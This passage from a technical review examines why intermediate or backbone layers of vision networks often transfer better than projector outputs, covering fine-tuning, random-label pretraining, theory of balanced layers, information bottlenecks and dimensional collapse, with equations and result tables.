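Changing the positive pairs requires pretraining a new network each time. Odonnat and colleagues instead started from one pretrained network and brought it closer to each downstream task by fine-tuning. They used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained to classify the 14 million images in ImageNet-21K. They probed it block by block, fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four datasets, and probed each copy again.

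The datasets were Flowers102 (flower species), CIFAR-10, and two severely corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, one with altered contrast and one with speckle noise. The researchers had no direct measure of how far each dataset was from the pretraining data, so they used accuracy after fine-tuning as a rough substitute. This accuracy was 99.2% on Flowers102, 99.0% on CIFAR-10, 97.2% with altered contrast, and 89.6% with speckle noise.

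Before fine-tuning, the last block did well on the datasets ranked closest to pretraining, but intermediate blocks had a growing advantage as the datasets got further from it. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last block. The architecture therefore does not force late blocks to do worse on noisy images, since training on the downstream task removed the problem.

The second half of this result is weaker evidence than it looks. Fine-tuning trains the last representation so that a linear output layer can predict the downstream labels from it. The probe is also a linear layer that predicts those labels, so the last block should do well whenever fine-tuning succeeds. Fine-tuning could have improved the last block whether it was originally badly optimised or fitted to a different task.

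Comparing the datasets before fine-tuning is more informative. CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions have the same ten classes, so a difference between them cannot come from a change in what the probe has to predict. The probes were also trained on corrupted pictures before being tested on new ones, whereas the probes in the ImageNet experiment were trained only on clean pictures. Distribution shift is therefore a plausible cause. But noise also makes the pictures harder to recognise, and accuracy after fine-tuning reflects that difficulty as well as distance from the pretraining data.

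Odonnat and colleagues used the same experiment in their earlier paper, which blamed distribution shift. They argued that *Layer by Layer* had missed the decline in late layers in most vision models because it tested them on ImageNet, which was part of their pretraining data. They are more cautious in their later paper, where they call their wider findings on vision models observational because the models also differ in architecture, pretraining loss and data. The fine-tuning experiment avoids those differences by using a single network, but it changes the labels and the images together. Fine-tuning on the noisy pictures with unrelated labels would help separate the two effects. If the last block still improved for the original ten classes, training on the right kind of image would be enough to produce the improvement.

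### Pretraining on random labels

Random labels are the extreme case of a mismatch in what a network predicts, because they are unrelated to the pictures. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a 16-layer VGG on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. They then scaled each layer's weights back to their original overall size, since larger weights can speed up learning on their own. Finally, they gave the network a new output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on 25,000 different pictures, using either the real labels or new random ones.

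In one setup, pretraining on pictures randomly assigned to five classes made the network learn new pictures faster than a network trained from scratch. In another, with 50 random classes and slightly larger initial weights, pretraining made it learn more slowly. When the new task used real labels, final accuracy on test pictures was lower than from scratch in both setups. Over a larger set of experiments, random-label pretraining very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it down. The pretraining labels were random in every case, so a complete mismatch between the tasks did not determine whether pretraining would speed up or slow down learning.

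The speed-up comes from what the network learns about the pictures themselves. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes the directions in which they vary, and let $\Sigma_w$ be the covariance matrix of the first layer's weights after training. Maennel and colleagues proved that if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the initial weights favour no direction, then on average over training runs

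$$\Sigma_x v_i = \sigma_i^2 v_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Sigma_w v_i = \tau_i^2 v_i,$$

provided that the variances $\sigma_i^2$ are all different. Each direction $v_i$ that describes variation in the inputs thus also describes variation in the weights, though its strength $\tau_i$ may differ. The proof rests on symmetry. Random labels and initial weights single out no direction, so the inputs are the only possible source of structure in the average result. Experiments on real photographs showed approximately the same pattern, with real labels as well as random ones.

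To test whether this structure explains the faster learning, the researchers skipped pretraining and drew first-layer filters at random from a distribution with the same covariance. In a small network, this reproduced almost all of the speed-up. They then built filters for three successive layers using only the images' statistics. Test accuracy on real labels was 40% after 100 training steps, against 31% with ordinary random weights, and 56% against 53% after 1,000 steps. These gains matched those from copying the same three layers from a network trained on random labels.

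The harm came mainly from the later layers. The units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative. In the setup that slowed learning, many late units stopped responding to almost all pictures as soon as fine-tuning began. A unit that outputs zero for every picture receives no gradient, so it cannot recover, which leaves the network with fewer working units for the new task. Making a layer wider reduced the harm, even though the labels were just as random.

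This agrees with the misalignment account that early layers learn something general and that specialisation in later layers can hurt. But the harm here comes from a loss of working units rather than from features that suit the wrong labels. The experiments also don't show that early layers are the better ones to copy, because copying more layers sped up learning further in the setups where pretraining helped. And they measured how quickly a network learns during fine-tuning, not how well a probe performs on a frozen layer.

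*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) comes closer to that question, and to the missing control with random groups. It trained networks with a projector on random labels and used data augmentation, giving every altered copy of a picture the same label as the original. The projector fit all the random labels perfectly, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, could still recognise the real classes from the network's embeddings. It did clearly better than with embeddings from networks trained on random labels without augmentation.

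Augmentation makes this possible by adding a useful task to the meaningless one. The network has to give all the augmented copies of a picture the same label, so it must learn what stays the same when the picture is cropped or recoloured, much as SimCLR does. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out of their experiments for this reason, and point out that giving every picture its own label and augmenting heavily amounts to an existing self-supervised method. A network can therefore fit labels in its projector that are useless downstream and still learn transferable features, if fitting those labels also requires learning something general about the pictures.

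## What theory says about the layer before the loss

The data processing inequality does not show that the backbone output should transfer better than the projector output. It implies that a later layer cannot hold more information about a photograph than an earlier one, but this is true of every network, including the supervised ones whose last layer works best. By the same reasoning, the raw pixels should transfer better than any layer. Xu and colleagues use this example to argue that mutual information is a poor measure for machine learning, because by that measure no feature could improve on the pixels.

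The inequality also doesn't account for how a probe reads a layer. Suppose a photograph has a shape $s$ and a colour $c$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A layer that outputs $s$ and the product $sc$ determines the colour exactly, but neither number is correlated with the colour, so linear regression predicts it no better than guessing. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear probe on that layer predicts the colour perfectly, even though the layer holds no new information.

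### A loss that ignores colour

The same two features show what the pretraining loss does and doesn't require. Suppose augmentation preserves the shape and redraws the colour at random, so the two copies in a positive pair share a shape but have unrelated colours. Theorists often replace SimCLR's loss with a simpler one, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}[z^\top z^+] + \mathbb{E}[(z^\top z^-)^2],$$

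where $z^+$ is the output for the other copy in the pair and $z^-$ the output for an unrelated photograph. If the projector outputs $z = (as,\ bc)$, then $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of shape and colour, and the loss works out to

$$\mathcal{L} = (a^2-1)^2 - 1 + b^4.$$

It is lowest when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the best output is blind to colour.

Now suppose the backbone represents colour with strength $w_1$ and the projector multiplies it by $w_2$, so that $b = w_1w_2$. The loss depends only on this product, so it is equally low when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, where a probe on the backbone can recover the colour perfectly, and when $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, where the backbone has lost the colour. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the projector removes such information, but the loss does not require the backbone to keep it. The misalignment account therefore needs another assumption about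 which of these solutions training finds.

### Why earlier layers weight features more evenly

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, derived such a premise for a backbone and projector that are each a single linear layer, with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. The central condition is that the two layers are balanced:

$$W_1W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2.$$

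Balanced layers have the same singular values, and the output directions that $W_1$ stretches most are the input directions that $W_2$ stretches most. Both layers therefore scale each feature by the same factor, so its strength at the projector output is the square of its strength at the backbone output.

Suppose augmentation redraws the colour in 99% of copies instead of all of them. The loss is then lowest when shape has a strength of 1 and colour a strength of 0.01 at the projector output. In a balanced network, shape also has a strength of 1 at the backbone output, but colour has a strength of 0.1, ten times its strength after the projector.

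A linear probe can still read colour from either place, but it needs more labelled examples when colour is weak. Xue and colleagues measure this with $r = (\rho/\gamma)^2$, where $\rho$ is the largest length of any representation and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the best linear boundary separates the two classes. The number of examples that a maximum-margin classifier needs grows with $r$. For the two-feature example, this gives:

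| | Backbone output | Projector output |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of shape | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of colour | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $r$ when the downstream label is the colour | 101 | 10,001 |
| $r$ when the downstream label is the shape | 1.01 | 1.0001 |

The backbone output is far better for the task that pretraining discourages and very slightly worse for the task it rewards, as the misalignment account predicts.

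Xue and colleagues give two reasons to expect balance. First, of the many pairs of weights that reach the lowest possible loss, the pair with the smallest overall size is balanced. Second, layers that start out balanced stay balanced under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. This second result holds for any loss and any number of linear layers, so it covers supervised training too. However, ordinary random starting weights aren't exactly balanced.

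They also assume that the input features are independent, that augmentation randomises each one with its own probability and then adds noise, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Finally, they assume that a network trained without a projector would learn a representation equivalent to the projector output. One theorem can then cover both benefits of a projector, because the backbone output outperforms the projector output under the same conditions as it outperforms a network trained without a projector. In real networks, these two comparisons can give different results.

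### When the backbone output is better

Let $\phi$ be the size of a feature in the pretraining data, $\alpha$ the probability that augmentation randomises it, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. If the output has room for the feature, its weight at the projector output is

$$c = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi}{\phi^2+\sigma^2},$$

and its weight at the backbone output is $\sqrt{c}$. The backbone output is the better choice when $c$ is low for the feature that the downstream task needs. This happens in three cases:

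- augmentation disrupts the feature too much
- the feature is too weak in the pretraining data
- the feature is too strong in the pretraining data

The plain misalignment account predicts the first two cases but not the third, in which the feature that matters downstream is prominent in pretraining and augmentation does not single it out. The backbone output still transfers better in that case because the loss evens out the sizes of features. Suppose there is no noise or randomisation, shape has size 1 and colour has size 4. The weights at the projector output are 1 and 1/4, so both features end up with size 1. At the backbone output, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so colour still has twice the size of shape. For a downstream task about colour, $r$ is 1.25 at the backbone output and 2 at the projector output. Xue and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a projector still helps when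 the pretraining task seems to suit the downstream one.

One experiment tested the three cases by pasting handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs, training ResNet-18s on the combined images with SimCLR, and then probing for plain digits. In each positive pair, one copy kept its digit and the other lost it with a set probability. The backbone output gave higher accuracy than the projector output, and the gap widened as that probability rose. Making the digits more visible hardly affected accuracy at the backbone output, but at the projector output accuracy first rose and then fell.

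A second test used natural photographs, and the downstream task was to say whether a picture was mainly red, green or blue. As the colours in the pretraining pictures became more distinct, the gap tended to narrow and then widen. This happened even when the experimenters changed only which photographs they trained on, without editing any.

With $L$ balanced linear layers, the difficulty of a downstream task at layer $\ell$ is

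$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_j c_j^{2\ell/L}\,\hat\phi_j^2}{c_*^{2\ell/L}\,\hat\phi_*^2},$$

where $\hat\phi_j$ is the size of feature $j$ in the downstream data and the star marks the feature that determines the label. If pretraining gives that feature the largest weight, the last layer is best. If pretraining gives it the smallest, the first layer is best. In between, depth suppresses some distracting features and amplifies others, so an intermediate layer can be best. In a simulated 12-layer network, the best layer moved earlier as the weight on the useful feature fell.

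This formula is close to a mathematical statement of the misalignment account. It includes the downstream task directly, and the weights $c_j$ depend only on the pretraining task, so they measure the mismatch without using information about which layer transfers best.

### What uneven weighting cannot explain

In a linear network, both layers contain the same features at different strengths, and a probe with enough labels can undo the difference. Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023) proved a version of this in *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*. They showed that stretching or shrinking the useful direction has a negligible effect on test error when labelled examples greatly outnumber the representation's dimensions, unless the probe has an unreasonably large penalty on its weights.

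So uneven weighting probably does not explain most of the gap on ImageNet, where a probe has more than 600 labelled images for each of the 2,048 numbers in the backbone output. Uneven weighting could still matter if the probe's training stopped well short of its best solution. The result also fits Bordes and colleagues' finding that the gap disappeared when the projector was linear and at least as wide as the backbone output.

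Gui and colleagues also showed that a linear projector can make features better or worse for the same downstream task. They assumed a fixed, well-trained backbone whose output forms two round clusters centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a downstream task of telling the clusters apart. Augmentation adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each point. For an approximation of the contrastive loss that holds when the clusters are far apart, the best projector stretches the direction between them if the temperature is above

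$$\tau^* = \frac{2\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{(1+\sigma^2+\lVert\mu\rVert^2)\,\log(1+2\sigma^2)},$$

and compresses that direction if the temperature is below it. When labels are scarce relative to the dimension, stretching helps the probe and compression hurts it. In a test on a pretrained ResNet-18, raising the temperature increased probe accuracy at the output of a newly trained linear projector.

The downstream task needs the same feature throughout, so the sign of the gap in this model depends on the temperature and the strength of augmentation, which are both part of the pretraining task. Xue and colleagues object that in practice the backbone and projector train together, and that an analysis of a fixed backbone can't show why adding a projector improves the backbone.

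### Features that the projector drops

Uneven weighting also does not preserve a feature that augmentation destroys completely. In the linear network, such a feature has zero strength at the projector output, so its strength in the backbone, which is the square root of that value, is also zero. To show that a backbone can keep such a feature, Xue and colleagues used a small nonlinear network in which each feature passes through its own chain of two units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds a trainable threshold.

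In this setting, augmentation preserves one feature, such as shape, and completely randomises another, such as colour. Both thresholds start at $b_0$. Under certain conditions on the starting weights, gradient flow provably drives the strength of colour to zero at the projector output but leaves it at $\sqrt{b_0}$ or more at the backbone output. For example, if the thresholds start at 0.01, colour keeps a strength of at least 0.1 at the backbone output.

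In the proof, training shrinks the weights on colour and raises the thresholds in both layers as long as colour reaches the projector's output. As the projector's threshold blocks colour, the gradient also fades, so the backbone's weights on colour stop shrinking before colour disappears there. The colour that remains in the backbone therefore comes from its initial weights. The theorem shows only that lower layers can keep features that higher layers lose, although Xue and colleagues describe the lower layers as learning them.

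Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, eventually removes colour from the backbone as well. Xue and colleagues argue that the usual values are too small for this to matter. In the digit experiment, stronger weight decay reduced the advantage of the backbone output and could reverse it, although the positive pairs and the downstream task stayed the same.

No downstream task appears in this theorem. It says which features survive, and the misalignment account has to add that some downstream task needs them. Xue and colleagues proved a matching result for supervised training, in which a feature that distinguishes subclasses survives in the backbone but not in the projector. They tested it on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broad groups, by training networks on the broad labels alone:

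| Training loss | Labels probed | Backbone accuracy | Projector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 20 broad | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 100 fine | 36.0% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary supervised | 20 broad | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary supervised | 100 fine | 33.7% | 29.7% |

The supervised contrastive loss treats any two pictures with the same label as a positive pair. With both losses, the gap was small on the labels used in training and much larger on the finer labels. The pictures were of the same kind throughout, so distribution shift can't explain the difference, but the greater difficulty of telling 100 classes apart might.

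### A projector with nothing to learn

If uneven weighting is what makes a projector useful, a fixed set of uneven weights should do the same job. Xue and colleagues replaced the projector with a head that has no trainable parameters and divides each successive number in the backbone output by a larger power of a constant $\kappa > 1$:

$$h(r) = \left[r_1,\ \frac{r_2}{\kappa},\ \frac{r_3}{\kappa^2},\ \ldots,\ \frac{r_p}{\kappa^{p-1}}\right].$$

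They discarded this head after training, as they did the ordinary projector, and compared the backbones:

| Downstream test | No head | Trained projector | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, after SimCLR on photographs with digits | 77.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Fine CIFAR-100 classes, after supervised contrastive training | 21.8% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Fine CIFAR-100 classes, after ordinary supervised training | 31.4% | 33.7% | 32.2% |
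| Urban or country cars, with unusual backgrounds and few labels | 82.2% | 86.1% | 87.0% |

The fixed head matched or beat the trained projector in two of the four tests. On the fine CIFAR-100 classes, it gave about three-fifths of the projector's gain after supervised contrastive training and one-third after ordinary supervised training. Xue and colleagues conclude that reweighting accounts for all or most of the benefit. That conclusion fits the first and last rows better than the middle two.

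As well as reweighting features, the fixed head can shield part of the representation from the loss. In the second test $\kappa$ was 1.5, so the head divided the twentieth number in the representation by more than 2,000, and most of the representation had almost no effect on the loss. The experiment therefore shows that a projector can improve the backbone without learning anything, but not whether the improvement comes from mild reweighting or from shielding part of the representation.

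### The projector as an information bottleneck

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, approached the question through mutual information. They assume that information flows along a chain,

$$Y \to X \to Z_1 \to Z_2 \to R,$$

from the downstream label $Y$ to the photograph $X$, the backbone output $Z_1$, the projector output $Z_2$ and finally the self-supervised target $R$. Under this assumption, they proved a lower and an upper bound on how much the backbone output says about the label:

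$$I(R;Y) - \big[I(Z_1;Z_2) - I(Z_1;R)\big] \ \le\ I(Y;Z_1)\ \le\ I(Y;Z_2) + H(Z_1 \mid Z_2).$$

The last term, $H(Z_1 \mid Z_2)$, is the information in the backbone output that the projector discards. Both bounds rise when $I(Z_1;Z_2)$ falls, meaning the projector passes on less of the backbone output. The lower bound also rises with $I(Z_1;R)$, the information the backbone shares with the target. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a good projector should be a bottleneck that filters out whatever is irrelevant to the contrastive loss.

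The bounds are too loose to establish this. One of the paper's lemmas gives $I(Z_1;R) \le I(Z_1;Z_2)$, so the bracket in the lower bound is never negative, and the whole bound never exceeds $I(R;Y)$. But the data processing inequality, applied to the same chain, already gives $I(Y;Z_1) \ge I(R;Y)$ for any projector. The new lower bound is therefore never stronger than that inequality, which was already too weak. The upper bound adds all the information the projector discarded to the information its output carries about the label, so discarding more raises the bound without raising $I(Y;Z_1)$.

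The last arrow in the chain is also doubtful. It implies that the target depends on the photograph only through the projector output, but in SimCLR the choice of positive pairs determines which copies belong together before the network processes them.

The downstream label appears in both bounds, and $I(R;Y)$ could measure how well the pretraining target matches it. But Ouyang and colleagues treat $I(R;Y)$ as a constant, so they don't show how the gap should change as the match gets worse. Mutual information also doesn't measure what a linear probe can read.

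Their experiments are more useful than the bounds. They compared projectors of different depths, widths and designs, estimating the bounds with substitutes because mutual information is hard to compute. The estimates correlated strongly with the backbone's probe accuracy. They then built three kinds of narrower bottleneck:

- a penalty on an estimate of $I(Z_1;Z_2)$
- a projector that rounds each output to a few values
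- a sparse projector that keeps only its most active hidden units

They tried each bottleneck with SimCLR and Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class ImageNet. The backbone's accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.26 to 3.99 points. With the sparse projector, for example, Barlow Twins went from 64.2% to 68.2% on CIFAR-100. When they varied the strength of each bottleneck for SimCLR on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose and then fell as the projector discarded more information.

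A moderately lossy projector therefore seems to help the backbone trained beneath it. This is more relevant to why training with a projector is useful, which the misalignment account leaves open, than to why the backbone output outperforms the projector output. The downstream task was always to classify images from the pretraining dataset, so the tests don't show whether a narrower bottleneck works better when the mismatch is larger.

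### Flattening the directions of augmentation

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) expresses in geometric terms the idea that a projector removes what augmentation changes. Gradually rotating a photograph moves its backbone representation along a curve, whose initial direction is a vector $v$. Other continuous distortions, such as changes of hue, add their own vectors, and together these span the space of augmentation directions at that point.

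Let $J_h$ be the matrix of derivatives of the projector output with respect to the backbone output. If a small distortion leaves the projector output unchanged, the chain rule gives

$$J_h v = 0$$

for every augmentation direction $v$. The projector has flattened these directions, so a small step along any of them in the backbone output makes no difference after the projector. Chaudhry then proved that the projector output carries less information about the distortion than the backbone output does. The measure is Fisher information, which describes how precisely one could estimate the angle or the hue from a noisy copy of the representation.

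The theorem assumes that the projector has become invariant and that both the projector and the continuous distortions are smooth. Its proof also assumes that the backbone is not already invariant. In the shape-and-colour example, this last assumption means that training produced $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. Chaudhry justifies it by the backbone's random starting weights and high capacity, but neither guarantees what the backbone retains after training. The theorem therefore describes what the projector removes if the backbone has kept it, but explaining why the backbone keeps it requires an argument such as Xue's.

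The theorem concerns only information about the distortions, not the downstream task. It applies to transfer when the downstream label depends on something that augmentation alters, as in Chaudhry's example of classifying cat breeds by coat colour. It does not explain why the projector output is worse at tasks for which the distortions are irrelevant.

In a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the spread of rotated copies of a picture around their centre was 21.85 times smaller after the projector than before it, mostly because the whole representation shrank. The spread is a squared distance. In plain distance, the copies moved closer together by a factor of 4.76 and the classes by a factor of 3.89, so the copies were only 1.22 times closer together relative to the distance between classes. In a small vision transformer, the spread fell by a factor of 4,015, but the copies were 1.14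 times closer together relative to the distance between classes.

The flattening was also incomplete. A linear probe for the angle of rotation scored 52.3% on the backbone output and 37.6% on the projector output, while a nonlinear probe scored 55.5% and 43.6%. Part of the drop in the linear probe's score therefore came from the projector rearranging information in a way that a nonlinear probe could reverse.

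Chaudhry then examined public models released with their projectors. In a DINO vision transformer, the projector raised the average cosine similarity between pictures with altered hues and the originals by 0.23. The projectors of VICReg and Barlow Twins lowered it by 0.40 and 0.39. Chaudhry attributes the decreases to these two methods' losses, which require the projector's outputs to vary in many uncorrelated directions.

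Yet the VICReg networks that Kuang and colleagues trained had a clear gap between backbone and projector, so flattening the augmentation directions can't be the general cause of the gap. Chaudhry proposes more broadly that a projector shields the backbone from the effect of its loss, whether that effect is compression or spread.

In another experiment, Chaudhry changed the projector's depth while keeping the pretraining and downstream tasks the same:

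| Projector | Backbone probe accuracy | Projector probe accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 68.1% | 64.2% | 3.9 |
| Two layers | 73.4% | 56.5% | 16.9 |
| Three layers | 75.2% | 51.1% | 24.1 |

A deeper projector was better for the backbone but worse for the projector's own output. This is compatible with the misalignment account, since a deeper projector has more capacity to fit the pretraining task, but one could not have predicted it from the size of the mismatch alone.

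A loss can also have effects unrelated to any downstream task. Chaudhry argues that a curved projector helps a network escape collapse. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, use a linearised model to argue that dimensional collapse occurs mainly in whichever layer the loss is applied to.

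## Dimensional collapse and training stability as rival explanations

A projector raises two questions that studies often merge: why training with one improves the backbone, and why the backbone output then beats the projector output. Three probe accuracies keep them apart. Train a backbone with a projector, and let $a_h$ and $a_z$ be the accuracies before and after the projector. Then train the same backbone without a projector, and let $a_0$ be the accuracy at its output:

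$$\text{benefit of training with a projector} = a_h - a_0, \qquad \text{benefit of removing it} = a_h - a_z.$$

In the SimCLR experiments of Chen and colleagues, training with a projector and removing it afterward each gave a benefit of more than ten points. The misalignment account directly addresses only the benefit of removing the projector. The benefit of training with one is measured by comparing two training runs, so anything that changes how training proceeds could explain it.

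Misalignment can explain the first benefit only if, without a projector, the backbone's own last layers specialise instead and leave some earlier layer as good as a backbone trained with a projector. In that case, the projector would only provide layers to discard. Theories of collapse and training stability hold instead that the projector changes what the backbone learns.

### Measuring dimensional collapse

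Take the representations $z_1,\dots,z_N$ of $N$ inputs, with mean $\bar z$. Their covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top.$$

Each eigenvector of $C$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. Dimensional collapse means that some eigenvalues are zero or close to it. Suppose four pictures have the representations $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(0.1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.1,0.1)$. Then

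$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4.505 & 4.495\\ 4.495 & 4.505\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 9 and 0.01. Both numbers in the representation vary equally, but nearly all the variation lies along one diagonal. A linear probe can still tell the third picture from the fourth, though it needs large weights to do so. If the smaller eigenvalue were exactly zero, the two pictures would have the same representation.

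*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in SimCLR. Several eigenvalues of its 128-dimensional projector output fell to nearly zero, even though the loss pushes different photographs apart. When SimCLR was trained without a projector, the collapse appeared in the backbone output instead.

### Two causes of collapse

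Jing and colleagues derived two causes in simplified networks. In a single linear layer, $z = Wx$, the weights follow

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1,$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ describes how photographs differ from one another and $\hat\Sigma_1$ how altered copies of one photograph differ. Both give more weight to the pairs that matter most to the loss. If augmentation varies a direction more than the photographs do, $X$ has a negative eigenvalue there. With variances of 2 and 1, for example, the eigenvalue is $-1$ and the weights along that direction shrink as $e^{-t}$.

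The second cause needs at least two layers but no strong augmentation. Neighbouring weight matrices line up during training, so that each direction has a strength $\sigma_1$ in the first layer and $\sigma_2$ in the second. These grow as

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = g\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = g\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,$$

where $g>0$ measures how far the variation between photographs exceeds the variation from augmentation. If the two strengths are equal, both grow at the rate $g\sigma^3$. A direction that starts with a tenth of another's strength therefore grows a thousand times more slowly at first, compared with ten times more slowly in a single layer. Weak directions fall ever further behind. In simulations with small networks, adding layers collapsed more dimensions, with or without nonlinear steps between them.

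Only the second cause is a rival explanation to misalignment. The first removes whatever augmentation disturbs, which the misalignment account also predicts SimCLR will discard. The second can suppress a direction just because it started out weak, even if it would help with both the pretraining and downstream tasks.

The derivations treat augmentation as added noise and leave out the normalisation in SimCLR's loss. The result on strong augmentation also holds $X$ fixed, although $X$ changes with the representations in real training.

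### DirectCLR

If a projector helps by confining the loss to a few directions, a much simpler device should do the same job. Jing and colleagues built one, *DirectCLR*, which has no projector. It applies the contrastive loss to a fixed part of the backbone's 2,048 numbers and ignores the rest during training. Downstream, the user reads all of them. They compared it with several projectors, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each time:

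| Projector used in training | Backbone accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Trained linear, restricted to an orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| Trained linear, restricted to a diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
| Trained linear | 61.1% |
| Fixed linear, low rank | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (equivalent to a fixed, low-rank diagonal matrix) | 62.7% |
| Trained nonlinear, two layers | 66.5% |

An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so the loss depends on the same geometry as it would without a projector, and accuracy hardly changes. A fixed low-rank matrix removes some directions from the loss's input and raises accuracy by about 11 points. It can't specialise in the pretraining task because training never changes it, so most of the benefit of training with a projector doesn't require the projector to learn anything.

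However, the choice of hidden directions has to stay the same throughout training. When Jing and colleagues applied the loss to a new random selection of numbers at every step, accuracy was only 43.0%.

The ignored numbers are useful because the ResNet has a shortcut that adds the last block's input to its output. The loss trains that input through the block, and the shortcut copies it into the whole representation, including the part the loss ignores. Jing and colleagues conclude that the last block acts as a nonlinear projector. Bordes and colleagues likewise attribute most of DirectCLR's success to the shortcut.

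### Does an earlier layer do as well?

DirectCLR is thus the closest thing to a test of the extra assumption that the misalignment explanation needs. Part of its representation comes largely from before the last block, and the method recovers about three-quarters of the benefit of a nonlinear projector. Probing only the dimensions that the loss acted on gave 47.9% accuracy, almost 15 points less than probing the whole representation. A gap like the one between backbone and projector can therefore arise inside a backbone, although part of this gap comes from giving the probe fewer dimensions.

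But DirectCLR also changes where the loss acts, so it can't show how good the earlier layers of ordinary SimCLR are without a projector. Wang and colleagues' result for MoCo v1, which has no projector, supports the part of the assumption that says an earlier layer can beat the last. It doesn't show that that layer matches a backbone trained with a projector.

Manna and colleagues asked why the end of the backbone can't serve as its own projector. They compared the covariance spectra of SimCLR networks trained with and without a projector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class ImageNet. Removing the projector collapsed the backbone's last layer but left the spectrum of the layer before it almost unchanged, so the last layer apparently takes over the projector's role. But layers with similar spectra can have different features, and the study did not measure the earlier layer's probe accuracy.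 A follow-up could probe every layer of a SimCLR network trained without a projector and compare the best accuracy with $a_h$.

### Directions that the loss cannot see

Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that the backbone output had the lowest rank without a projector, a higher rank with a linear one and the highest with a nonlinear one. Backbone accuracy followed the same order, as did the difference in rank between the backbone and projector outputs (0, 1,173 and 1,307). They suggest that this difference may be the main reason the backbone output generalises better.

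Except on ImageNet, the backbones had 2,048 outputs and the projectors had 128, so most of the difference in rank between them follows from the design. The correlation with accuracy is also based on only three designs.

Their next experiment is more informative. A linear projector $A$ splits every backbone representation into two parts, $h = h_r + h_n$, with $Ah_n = 0$, so the loss does not depend on $h_n$. Even so, probes on $h_n$ did nearly as well as probes on the whole of $h$. They also did better than probes on $z$ on every dataset except ImageNet, where $z$ did better and the projector had as many outputs as the backbone. When the projector has 128 outputs, $h_n$ has at least 1,920 dimensions, which favours it over $z$. Still, the backbone clearly keeps class information that the projector drops, as the misalignment account requires.

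Gupta and colleagues also compared trained and fixed projectors with linear probes:

| Projector used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 54.8% | 35.0% |
| Fixed random | 90.8% | 63.3% | 46.4% |
| DirectCLR | 90.2% | 65.2% | 46.7% |
| Trained | 91.1% | 68.0% | 50.6% |

A fixed random projector gave between 64% and 88% of the trained projector's benefit, which agrees well with the ImageNet results for fixed matrices. In a test on TinyImageNet that used nearest neighbours instead of a linear probe, it hardly mattered which directions the loss acted on. Accuracy was 32.2% with the 128 strongest directions in the backbone output, 31.6% with the 128 weakest and 32.9% with a random projector, compared with 28.2% without a projector.

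The two studies seem to disagree about whether a fixed linear projector beats a trained one. Gupta and colleagues report 38.4% for the trained projector and 33.1% for DirectCLR, which uses a fixed one. However, the same 38.4% appears in their main comparison, where they describe SimCLR's projector as nonlinear. If the 38.4% came from a nonlinear projector, the studies don't conflict, because Jing and colleagues also found that a trained nonlinear projector beats DirectCLR.

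### Regularising the last layer

If rank loss in the last layer does the damage, preventing it there should restore accuracy. Manna and colleagues added a penalty on the weights $W$ of the last layer alone,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.1\,\lVert WW^\top - I\rVert^2,$$

which keeps the layer from shrinking any output direction to nothing. They compared it with WeRank, which puts such a penalty on every layer:

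| Dataset | Projector | No penalty | Last layer only | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | No | 45.82% | 46.82% | 44.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 52.8% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 56.3% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 84.5% | 85.1% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 86.1% | 86.3% | 86.5% |

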